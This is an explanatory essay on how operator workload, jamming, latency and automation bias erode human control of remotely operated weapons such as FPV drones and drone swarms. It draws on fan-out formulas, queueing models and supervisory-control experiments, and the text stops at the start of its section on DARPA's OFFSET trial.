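# How Human Control of Remotely Operated Weapons Erodes as Operator Workload Rises

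## Remote operation and what controlling a weapon requires

A remotely operated weapon is one that a person steers, aims or authorises from a distance over a communications link. The simplest case is one pilot flying one first-person-view (FPV) attack drone. The drone carries a camera and an explosive charge, and the pilot, some kilometres away, watches the video and flies the drone into the target by hand. As long as the video arrives and the controls respond, hardly anyone would doubt that a human controls the weapon.

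The pilot's control of the weapon becomes doubtful when the pilot is given a second drone, or a twentieth, or when software has already marked the targets on the screen. It also becomes doubtful when images arrive late or the enemy jams the link. A named person may still have the job of choosing or approving each strike, but that person's role in the decision can become a formality or disappear. The evidence on how far this happens as workload rises is uneven.

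### The decisions in an attack

An attack involves at least six decisions. A person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, select it over others, authorise the strike, steer the weapon, and abort if the situation changes. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) divide the work further in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They list prioritising targets, timing the shot and detonating the charge separately.

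Even with a single drone, one person rarely makes all these decisions. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people involved in hitting a target with one FPV drone in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone used, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Needing so many people for a cheap weapon is one reason armies want software to take over some of the work.

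Steering was the first part of controlling a weapon to be automated. Scharre and Horowitz trace this to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. The equivalent on an FPV drone is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the weapon in the last part of its flight. The pilot clicks on a vehicle while the video still works, and the software begins to track it, which is called lock-on. According to the Kyiv Independent, the drone then keeps heading for that object even if interference breaks the connection. If the software chooses the object to lock on to, the machine has taken over selection as well as steering, which is a much bigger step.

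The table compares these two kinds of drone with two older weapons from Scharre and Horowitz's survey. One is automatic air defence, which at least 30 countries had or were developing by 2015. The other is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars and, if it finds one, dives on it.

| Decision | FPV drone flown by hand | FPV drone, pilot locks on | Supervised air defence | Harpy |
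|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | person | person | software | software |
| Identify | person | person | software | software |
| Select | person | person | software | software |
| Authorise | person, for this target | person, for this target | person, by switching on the automatic mode | person, by launching |
| Steer | person | software after lock-on | software | software |
| Abort | person, while the link holds | person, while the link holds | person, if quick enough | nobody |

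Some human authorisation always remains, but it comes earlier and covers more. For example, a person might approve strikes on anything that flies toward the base tonight, rather than on one truck now. Handing a decision to software need not reduce a person's control. Scharre and Horowitz argue that guided weapons gave people more control over force, because it is easier to answer for a bomb that hits the building someone chose than for bombs spread across a city. They also think it is meaningless to call a weapon "autonomous" without naming the task. A drone that steers itself to a target the pilot chose has little in common with one that picks its own target.

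### Nominal and effective control

An operator has nominal control of a weapon when the procedure assigns them the task of approving, supervising or aborting its actions. Effective control requires that the operator have the information, time, attention and communications link needed to change the outcome. When an operator keeps nominal control but loses effective control, the weapon has de facto autonomy, meaning that the machine's choice determines the outcome although a person is formally responsible for it.

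The worry is widespread. Human Rights Watch (2026) supports a call for states to ensure that life-and-death decisions "are not de facto automated". *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, says in its background discussion that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight more formal than meaningful. Neither measures how often this happens.

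### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses another set of terms, based on where the human stands relative to a "loop", roughly one cycle of decision. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop supervises and can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. When the human is out of the loop, no one approves or supervises attacks.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate the difference between approval and veto in terms of cause. A process that requires approval doesn't start until the operator acts, while one subject to a veto continues unless the operator stops it. They point out that a widely used scale of automation crosses this line without remark between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to object. The difference matters a good deal when the operator is overloaded.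 Requests for approval pile up, and the operator is tempted to grant them without checking properly. Under a veto, every attack the operator doesn't get to goes ahead.

The labels don't describe the quality of the person's involvement. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that someone who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on is in the loop as fully as someone who understands the inputs and can shape the result. His real-world example is C-RAM, an American system that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but has very little time to do so. A former operator he quotes described the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon, and thought it was close to the limit of human reaction. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, had made a similar point, counting some supervised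 weapons as "effectively out-of-the-loop" because the supervision was so limited.

Whether an operator is labelled in or out of the loop also depends on the stage of the attack. A pilot who locks on and then loses the link was in the loop when the target was chosen but is out of it for the last stretch of flight. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, adds that a person's involvement can change during an operation, so a fixed label may be wrong for part of it.

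DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the "loop" labels altogether. That seems to go too far, because they usefully distinguish weapons that fire when the operator does nothing from weapons that wait. But the labels describe procedures without ranking them by how much control the operator has. Baum and Laux note that a prepared supervisor with a working veto may provide better oversight than an approver who accepts every request without scrutiny.

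### What approval of each attack presupposes

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay for the Lieber Institute's law-of-war forum at West Point, Michael Carey writes that approving attacks one at a time depends on a communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare. He believes the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and he calls the requirement of human approval for every lethal attack "effectively dead". The operator also needs information good enough to disagree with the machine, a condition Carey does not list.

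Enemy jamming drowns out the radio signal, so the operator loses the video feed, the controls or both. Human control is still possible in some settings, though. Carey concedes that a drone's link can't be jammed if it runs through a fibre-optic cable, and that quieter areas still allow deliberate approval.

Latency leaves the operator less time to act, because the screen shows events moments after they happen and commands take effect moments after they are sent. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person even without delay. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which no driver can overrule in the moment. A person can only adjust its settings beforehand.

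Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. As it rises, the operator has less attention for each task. Suppose ten alerts reach one operator together, each needs thirty seconds of study, and all of them expire after a minute. The operator can study two, and the other eight get a glance or nothing, even though the procedure assigns a human reviewer to all ten. A separate modelling literature covers how many vehicles one person can handle before this happens, a number called the fan-out. Too little work can have a similar effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes an overseer of self-driving vehicles whose job is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off.

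The information condition is easy to overlook because a full screen can seem informative even when it isn't. An operator with a perfect link and an hour to spare still has no basis for overruling the software if the screen shows only a box marked "tank". The information need not be a picture. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying on a computer's reading of radar data. The pilot can still check the computer's identification against altitude, airspeed, friend-or-foe signals and the general situation, and so has grounds for holding fire. In a companion paper for CNAS, they call for enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. The philosopher Peter Asaro, cited in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), calls for good information together with time to deliberate and suitable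 training.

When this condition fails, the cause is often automation bias, which means acting on a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because no alert came. This match is looser than the others because jamming actually removes the link, whereas with automation bias the evidence stays on the screen and the person stops looking at it. Automation bias is not inevitable. Sterz and colleagues find the research on human oversight mixed, and they cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice.

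The conditions affect one another. Jamming can weaken the signal enough to blur the video before cutting it off, so the operator can lose information before losing the link. Heavy workload leaves less time for each decision, and a hurried operator has more reason to accept the machine's output without checking it.

### Overload and chosen autonomy

A person may also have no part in an attack because someone decided to leave them out. Writers on Ukraine often confuse this with overload, and the result may be the same for the target. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on the Ukrainian front, includes an example of each. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, more than one a minute around the clock, and people must validate the targets. If the reviewers stop checking properly, control has eroded, but the article doesn't give their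 number, so readers can't tell how heavy their workload is. Octopus, an interceptor drone, destroys incoming drones without a human approving each interception. Its designers never gave anyone that task, so the lack of approval isn't caused by overload.

The case for choosing autonomy in that setting is serious. The article argues that, against a mass attack, waiting for a person to approve every shot could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire under rules set in advance. It gives no figures, but navies automated missile defence for the same reason. Carey notes that the commander of a warship with the Aegis system selects among prepared modes for different threats rather than approving each interception. American policy allows for this. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not require a human in the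 loop, though officials often cite such a requirement. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and argue that as machines become more capable, officers should command them as they command subordinates, by giving them an intent and limits. But they judge that machines meet several principles of that style of command only in some contexts.

Control erodes when jamming cuts off a pilot who meant to keep watching, but a drone designed to cut its own link is a different case. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports one drone developer's claim that, around mid-2024, ten such drones cut their links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and even if it is true, it is not evidence about the effect of workload.

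A practical test for distinguishing deliberate delegation from overload is whether someone with authority decided on the delegation beforehand and set its limits. Under overload, the records usually still name a human approver on every form. The two can overlap. A commander who gives one operator forty drones, knowing that nobody can watch forty, has in a sense chosen to delegate, and commanders may adopt full autonomy because their operators are overloaded. The remedies still differ, since fewer weapons per operator or a better display may relieve overload, while a deliberate delegation has to be judged on its merits.

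### A test of effective control

One question separates effective control from the nominal kind: could this person, in the time available, have reached and enforced a different decision?

"Reached" covers information, time and attention. "Enforced" covers the link and whether anyone or anything acts on the person's command. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. They also require that overseers have fitting intentions. The test omits this requirement because a person who could have refused a bad strike but approved it still had control.

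An operator may control some decisions in an attack but not others. The pilot who locked on to a truck and then lost the link could have chosen another target, but could not have called the drone off when a bus pulled up alongside. Being unable to call off a weapon does not by itself make the attack autonomous. Nobody can recall an arrow or a bullet, and Scharre and Horowitz observe that some cruise missiles fly for hours after the last human decision. The important question is how much can change between that decision and the impact. An Aegis commander may control the choice of mode but not any single interception.

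Whether an operator controls a weapon depends on what would have happened if the operator had seen reason to object, and there is rarely evidence of that. A high approval rate does not settle the question, because an operator who approves 99 of 100 recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny or may have a very good machine.

Different kinds of evidence therefore address different aspects of control. Mathematical models can estimate when attention should run out, given assumptions about how long each task takes. Experiments come closest to testing control directly, because researchers can plant an error and count who catches it, but the participants know that nobody will die. Measurements of delay can show that a command could not have arrived in time, but not whether anyone would have sent one. Reports from Ukraine describe real combat, but often in the words of soldiers, officials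 and manufacturers with something to promote or conceal. Accident investigations can reconstruct a few decisions almost second by second, but nearly all of those decisions went wrong. Surveys and interviews record what operators and officers believe about their own control, and legal and policy texts set out the control they ought to have.

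## Models of how many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise while each stays above a set level of performance. The idea comes from research on search robots, not weapons. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich used a ratio of two times to measure how far a robot could extend one person's attention. Researchers still use the ratio to decide how many drones to give someone. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones, used it to choose fleet sizes. In its pilot sessions, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and replanning a route took about 51 seconds.

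### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to restore it. Olsen and Goodrich's example is a simple robot that drives in the direction its user sets until it reaches a tree or a rock and stops. Its neglect time is how long it drives before stopping. The interaction time covers everything the user then does, most of it mental: picking out the stopped robot from the others, taking in its surroundings, planning a new route and entering the command.

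Each vehicle occupies the operator for IT out of every cycle of NT + IT. If that comes to a tenth of the operator's time, ten vehicles fit. Fan-out (FO) is therefore the whole cycle divided by the part that needs a person:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

In the right-hand version, NT/IT is the number of other vehicles the operator can serve while one runs unattended, and the 1 is the vehicle the operator started with. A drone that runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention gives a fan-out of 10. An FPV drone flown by hand has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

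Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people race simulated robots through mazes. The robots all had the same controls but handled obstacles differently. The simplest kind stopped at every obstacle, a better kind bounced off, and the best planned a way around nearby obstacles. Users kept about 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planners, while the estimated human effort per interaction stayed about the same. That fits the formula, but the test is weaker than it looks because Olsen and Wood calculated the effort from the formula itself. They couldn't measure it directly because most of an interaction is thinking, which nobody can observe.

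Fan-out for the planning robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Halving the speed of the simplest robots roughly doubled their fan-out. Fan-out therefore depends on the vehicle, the screen, the terrain and the pace of the mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) calls it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every case.

The formula also assumes an ideal operator. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) explain that this operator would have to meet every request at once, so that no queue ever forms. The operator would also never sit idle while a vehicle needs help, and would always attend to the right vehicle. They say that these assumptions cannot hold.

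### Time lost to waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put the operator's imperfections into the formula as waiting times. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one (WTQ). It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything, which they call a loss of situation awareness (WTSA). Both waits lengthen the period in which the vehicle performs below standard, so both go underneath, next to interaction time:

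FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

If the same drone, with 9 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time, typically also spends half a minute in the queue and a minute and a half unnoticed, the denominator grows from 1 to 3 and fan-out falls from 10 to 4. The whole drop comes from the two minutes of waiting per cycle, since neither the drone's performance nor the operator's decision speed has changed. Even 4 is only an upper limit, because Cummings and Mitchell did not intend the formula to predict how many vehicles a given person could handle.

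They measured the waits in a simulation in which twelve participants, nine of them serving officers or officer cadets, each supervised four armed drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes on their own. The participants changed the routes when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. In the most automated version, the participants were on the loop. The software armed and fired by itself once the rules of engagement allowed it, and the participants had 30 seconds to veto each action.

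Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Even when the software did the firing, predicted capacity fell by 36%. Waits that participants failed to notice made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. These unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Participants struggled most with software that highlighted future bottlenecks and suggested ways around them. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

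Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The biggest loss came from unnoticed waits, which Cummings and Mitchell counted only when the participant was doing nothing else. At those moments the operator had time to act but did not know that anything needed doing. Unnoticed waits grew when there was more replanning to do, which suggests that a heavy load does harm even after the busy spell has passed, and counting an operator's free minutes would not measure that harm.

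### The operator as a queue

Someone using the extended formula has to measure the waits first, though queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate one of them in advance. Nehme and Cummings describe an earlier queueing model in which the operator is a single server, like the only clerk at a counter, and handles incoming requests one at a time. The model relies on the psychological premise that people can switch quickly between complex problems but can solve only one at once.

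Suppose each drone needs a decision every 10 minutes and a decision takes 1 minute on average. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random, decision times vary randomly around their average, and the operator answers in order of arrival. The mean time from request to answer is then

1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of decisions the operator can make per minute and λ is the number of requests arriving per minute. Here μ is 1. Five drones produce half a request per minute, so the mean time to an answer is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 minutes. With 8 drones it is 5 minutes, and with 9 it is 10. Adding the ninth drone costs as much time as adding the previous three did, and more.

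With 10 drones, requests arrive as fast as the operator can answer them, and the queue grows without limit. Ten is also the original formula's fan-out for these drones. The formula therefore treats as ideal an operator who is busy every second of the shift, with no spare time when two requests arrive together. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, the operator reaches that limit with 7 drones.

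A target may disappear before the operator answers. If it is available for 3 minutes, the share of answers that come too late is e^(−3(μ − λ)), which is about 22% with 5 drones and 55% with 8. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a drone swarm whose supervisor had to authorise each mission in response to a threat. Every mission went ahead when the authorisation came within 10 seconds of a confirmed threat, but none did when it took 20 seconds, because the data confirming the threat had expired. This deadline was a software setting, and the paper recommends basing it on how long people need to decide as well as on how often the sensors report. On a battlefield, the deadline may instead depend on when the target moves out of sight, for example under trees.

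These figures are approximations, mainly because requests in the simple queue arrive at the same rate however long the backlog gets. A drone that is circling while it waits for an answer may not send another request, so the backlog partly limits itself. The same thing happens when one repairman looks after several factory machines, since a machine that has already broken down can't break down again. The table applies the standard formulas for that case, from the teaching text *Machine-repairmen problem*, to the drones, with 10 minutes between each answer and the drone's next request.

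| Drones | Mean time to an answer, simple queue | Later than 3 minutes | Mean time if waiting drones add no requests | Later than 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 min | 22% | 1.5 min | 13% |
| 8 | 5 min | 55% | 2.1 min | 25% |
| 9 | 10 min | 74% | 2.4 min | 30% |

The difference is large. The repairman version shows no collapse at 10 drones, but delays keep growing, and with 20 drones each would spend about half its time waiting for an answer. This version is closer when a waiting drone holds its position over one target, like the broken machine. If the drone continues searching and adding targets to the list, the simple queue is closer.

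The simple queue also assumes that some decisions take almost no time and a few take very long. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which applies similar mathematics to remote supervisors of driverless cars, notes that this can be unrealistic. If every decision took exactly one minute, the mean time with 8 drones would be 3 minutes instead of 5. An operator might also skip requests that have already expired, which would shorten the wait for the rest.

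Clustering has the opposite effect, because five drones flying over the same convoy will all need a decision at about the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot training, estimates that ten robots sharing one human helper would keep that person busy for only 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". The simple queue model also assumes an operator who never tires or hurries. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) therefore includes the effect of workload on the operator in a queue-based simulation.

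So the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But under both sets of assumptions in the table, answers start arriving too late well before the operator is fully busy. With 5 drones, the operator is idle about half the time in both versions, yet between an eighth and about a fifth of the answers miss the deadline.

### Three ways to shorten the queue

An army that wants more of these requests handled in time can add operators, shorten the decisions, or let the weapons act without approval.

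If a second operator is added and the two answer requests from all 8 drones in a single queue, the mean time to an answer falls from 5 minutes to about 1.2, and the share of late answers falls from 55% to about 8%. If each operator instead handles only 4 of the drones, the figures are 1.7 minutes and 17%, because one operator will sometimes sit idle while the other has a backlog. However, the queue model omits a drawback of sharing, which is that whoever takes the next request may know nothing about that drone's situation. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of understanding a new situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robot can do.

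Adding operators also lowers the fan-out, the number of drones each person handles. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo object to pursuing a high fan-out "myopically". In their simulated bomb search, people working in pairs each handled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. In the harder version of the task, the pairs also reported less mental effort and answered more questions from a simulated commander. Whetten and colleagues interpret this as spare capacity and argue that it is worth having. Finding enough operators would be difficult, since armies turned to this software partly to save on crew.

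Shorter decisions work even better in theory. If each takes 15 seconds, the mean time to an answer with 8 drones drops to about 19 seconds, including less than 4 seconds of waiting. The operator, though, has a quarter of the earlier time for each decision. This doesn't harm judgement if a better screen has saved 45 seconds of searching through menus or typing coordinates. But if the operator used to spend that time studying the image, the queue has shrunk because the operator now does less checking.

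Software can reduce the effort of sending out drones. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types one sentence about houses that may be on fire, and the system sends up to five drones to look and returns the relevant camera frames. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains the gain in terms of fan-out. The effort of commanding independent robots grows in proportion to their number, whereas one command sent to many robots takes little effort per robot. That saving doesn't fully carry over to approving strikes. An operator can quickly approve twenty targets with one click, but still has to look at all twenty to judge them.

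Commanders may also be tempted to use the time saved to give each operator more drones. At 15 seconds per decision, the theoretical ceiling rises from 10 drones to 40. An operator assigned 32 drones would be busy 80% of the time, the same as with the original 8, but would have only 15 seconds for each target.

Letting the software strike without approval removes the delay altogether, and the usual compromise is to give the operator a veto instead. With 8 drones, 55% of the operator's answers come too late. When strikes need approval, those late answers mean missed targets, but if the software strikes after 3 minutes unless someone objects, they mean attacks that went ahead before the operator had finished reviewing them. A veto may still be the better choice against a mass missile attack.

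Commanders can also decline all three and accept missed targets. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI software agents, models human approval as the same kind of queue, with several operators. When the operators can't keep up, the system can add people, refer fewer cases to them, block that kind of action entirely, or deny by default any request nobody has answered. A weapon that denied by default would hold fire until an operator approved the strike. Human control would survive any workload, but more targets would be missed as the volume grew, and software in Ukraine already identifies thousands of targets a week.

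### Fan-out and the quality of decisions

The most serious limit of these models for questions about weapons is that fan-out measures success by whether the vehicles keep performing. Nehme and Cummings point out that neither version of the formula measures how well the mission as a whole goes. The formula also doesn't reflect whether the operator of an armed drone chose the right target. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, a drone that circled because its operator forgot to fire accumulated waiting time, which lowered the estimate of how many drones that person could handle, but promptly approving the wrong target would have added no waiting time.

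Suppose the one minute of interaction in the earlier example consists of 30 seconds replanning the drone's route and 30 seconds judging its target. Handing either task to software halves the interaction time and raises fan-out from 10 to 19. If software replans the route, a person still spends 30 seconds judging each target, but if software judges the targets, no person does. Fan-out alone therefore doesn't show whether a person still judges the targets.

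More autonomy raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time, shortening interactions, or both, but neither adds human judgement. Olsen and Wood's users kept more than three times as many planning robots moving as simple ones with no more attention to give, so each robot got a smaller share. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of a person's time that each vehicle takes, so an operator can give each drone 6 minutes an hour at a fan-out of 10 and 90 seconds at a fan-out of 40. *GURU* (2026) reports that in field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person could supervise 100 robots, though with repeated spells of measured overload. An even split would give each robot 36 seconds an hour.

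A drone that needs no steering takes up less of its operator's attention but may leave more time to study the target, which is the best argument for using autonomy to raise fan-out. But fan-out rises just as much when the time is saved by taking people out of the decision. Olsen and Goodrich observe that if software can solve a problem completely, "the human is not required at all". Fan-out grows without limit as interaction time approaches zero, so a weapon that operated without human input would score highest.

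Trust has a similar effect. Some of Olsen and Wood's users did not trust the robots to solve small problems and gave them shorter, safer goals, while others stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. These habits shorten neglect time and so lower fan-out. An operator with automation bias can therefore handle more drones, by this measure, than a careful one.

A planner who cared about judgement could instead start with the time a person needs for each target and work out how many drones that allows. If a proper decision takes a full minute, each drone produces one request every 10 minutes, and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time, one person can supervise 7 drones. Better autopilots would not raise this number. It could rise only if there were fewer targets to decide on, or if people could judge them well in less than a minute.

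## Experiments and field trials with one person supervising many vehicles

Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have tested how many vehicles one person can supervise, nearly always in simulation. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that in an early maze experiment by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task, and later results support them, with people coping with anything from one vehicle to several hundred depending on the job.

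### Search robots

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people had eight minutes to fetch objects from an unexplored building using two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The participant chose each robot's destination, and the robot found its own way there, though not always by a sensible route. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for recognising something in a video image. The score was the number of objects brought out, minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

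People with two robots fetched just under eight objects on average. The number rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, while the number of robots left behind kept rising. The best scores therefore came with four to six robots. With eight, each robot spent about half its time waiting for its operator. The fan-out formula would have given a limit of 2.5 to 4.3 robots, depending on the team size used for the measurements.

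Participants who found the cities quickly tended to score highest. Crandall and Cummings concluded that helping with this step, for example through automatic target recognition, would be an effective way to improve the results. This advice is sensible for fetching objects, but on an armed drone this slow step is when a person judges the target.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, report the same peak of four to six robots among 16 other participants and examine why participants did worse with eight robots than with six. Participants given eight robots could have left two of them parked, but only three people did so. The average participant sent more than six robots into the building in the first minute, then spent the last minute ordering robots out empty, too late to save some of them.

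So people may not notice that they have taken on too much, which is a reason for caution about studies that ask operators how many vehicles they could handle. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could manage 7.5 drones with software advising them what to do next, and 6.8 without it. These figures measure the operators' confidence, and most of Crandall's participants were confident enough to use all eight robots.

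### Armed drones and unhelpful advice

The waiting times in the previous section came from a simulation in which twelve people each supervised four armed drones. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describe what else went wrong in that experiment. Each participant did two half-hour sessions. The quieter session had 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or a drone that had to return early. The busier one had 13, some of them in groups of two or three within a minute.

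The participants used one of four displays. The simplest was a table of text, and the second showed the same information as a colour-coded timeline. The third added to the timeline by highlighting periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggesting which attack to postpone. The fourth had the timeline without those additions, and the software armed and fired unless the participant objected.

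In the quieter sessions, the display made no significant difference to the scores. In the busier ones, people with the recommendations did worst, behind even those with the plain table. They could ask headquarters to postpone an attack, which nearly always worked 15 minutes ahead but never at the last moment. The highlighted bottlenecks tempted them to keep asking. Under pressure, they treated a bottleneck predicted 15 minutes ahead as no less certain than one 5 minutes away. Solving one drone's conflict could also create another later in the schedule.

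The groups were very small, and a better-designed adviser might have helped. Still, the result suggests that more advice doesn't necessarily mean less work, because each recommendation gave the operator something else to evaluate.

Overloaded participants reacted in different ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. A second tried to manage all four, but left one drone circling for nearly five minutes, sent another through a danger zone and missed six targets. Concentrating on fewer drones was better for the mission, but its effect on human control depends on whether the neglected drones wait for approval before firing or fire unless someone objects.

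Participants were also more likely to attack cancelled targets when their workload was heavier, even though each had only four drones. Headquarters occasionally cancelled a target by sending a red chat message with an alert sound. Participants destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. The design gave each person two chances to make this mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the rate rose from roughly 1 in 24 to 7 in 36. These numbers are small, and the real number of chances depended on where each participant had sent the drones, but the difference was statistically significant.

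People made more of these mistakes with the plain table and with automatic firing than with the other two displays, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in the group with automatic firing. Automation bias can't explain the mistakes made with the plain table, because people using it fired every weapon themselves.

### How the limit rises with automation

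*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine earlier studies and found limits from 1 to 12 vehicles per person. The limit was one when the operator handled both navigation and the sensors with only basic flight control automated. It was four or five when software did some of the navigating and the operator approved its proposals. Limits of eight or more appeared only with still more automation.

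The highest figures came from jobs in which each vehicle needed very little from a person. One person could redirect up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew and navigated by themselves. The limit was eight for munitions that would find targets and divide them up among themselves, which no real munition could do at the time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that these are fast, one-way weapons with little time or fuel for a person to do more than set goals. The comparison also included air traffic controllers, who managed 11 aircraft, but those aircraft normally have pilots.

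The comparison is rough because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the automation levels themselves, after the fact, and most of the studies relied on an expert's opinion that the operators were coping. One study did record wrong attacks. Its researchers tried four, six and eight armed drones and settled on four after noticing that operators had grown used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals and hit more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

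### Swarms that change size

Most of these experiments kept the number of vehicles fixed for a whole session. In combat, the number changes as drones crash, run out of battery or join from another unit. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, by William Hunt and colleagues, tested how such changes affect the operator. The researchers recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. The drones came in four colours, and in every clip one drone vanished. Participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

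The first study, with 16 people, used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by no more than two between clips. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people rated their workload the same or higher after a slight decrease, and the same or lower after a slight increase. The second study, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changes of up to 16. The effect on the ratings faded as the changes got bigger, but accuracy now changed too. People named the missing colour correctly less often after an increase of eight or more, and slightly more often after a decrease of that size.

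Hunt and colleagues interpret the raised ratings after a small reduction in swarm size as mental effort left over from the larger swarm. A simpler explanation is that people who have just answered "5" tend to answer "5" again. That would keep ratings high as the swarm shrinks and low as it grows, which matches the data. The drop in accuracy after a large increase doesn't depend on self-ratings, and operators would face a similar increase if they suddenly took over a colleague's drones. But the paper gives no significance tests for any of these differences. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, and operators would then spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

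### Measuring workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask for a single rating after each clip. NASA's Task Load Index is a more detailed questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance after the task. Researchers can also add a small second task and time the responses, on the theory that people with spare attention respond faster.

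Mitchell and colleagues used both methods in the armed-drone experiment. Participants filled in the questionnaire without its physical item and answered commanders' questions in the chat window during the mission. Both measures showed that the busier sessions were harder, but only the response times differed significantly between displays. People whose software fired automatically answered about as slowly as those with the plain table, even though they had much less to do.

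Mitchell and colleagues think these participants had to work harder mentally to keep track of what the software was doing. The participants may also just have looked at the chat window less. Cancelled targets were announced there too, and the two groups that were slowest to answer were the two that destroyed more cancelled targets. With three people in each group this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a slow reply can result from missing a message as well as from high mental workload.

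Questionnaires come too late to help an operator who is already overloaded, and answering extra questions adds to the workload. Wearable sensors avoid both problems in principle. The largest field trial of one person supervising a swarm relied on them.

### The OFFSET trial

DARPA's OFFSET programme was about swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. The figure of 100 robots per person in the previous section comes from its last exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

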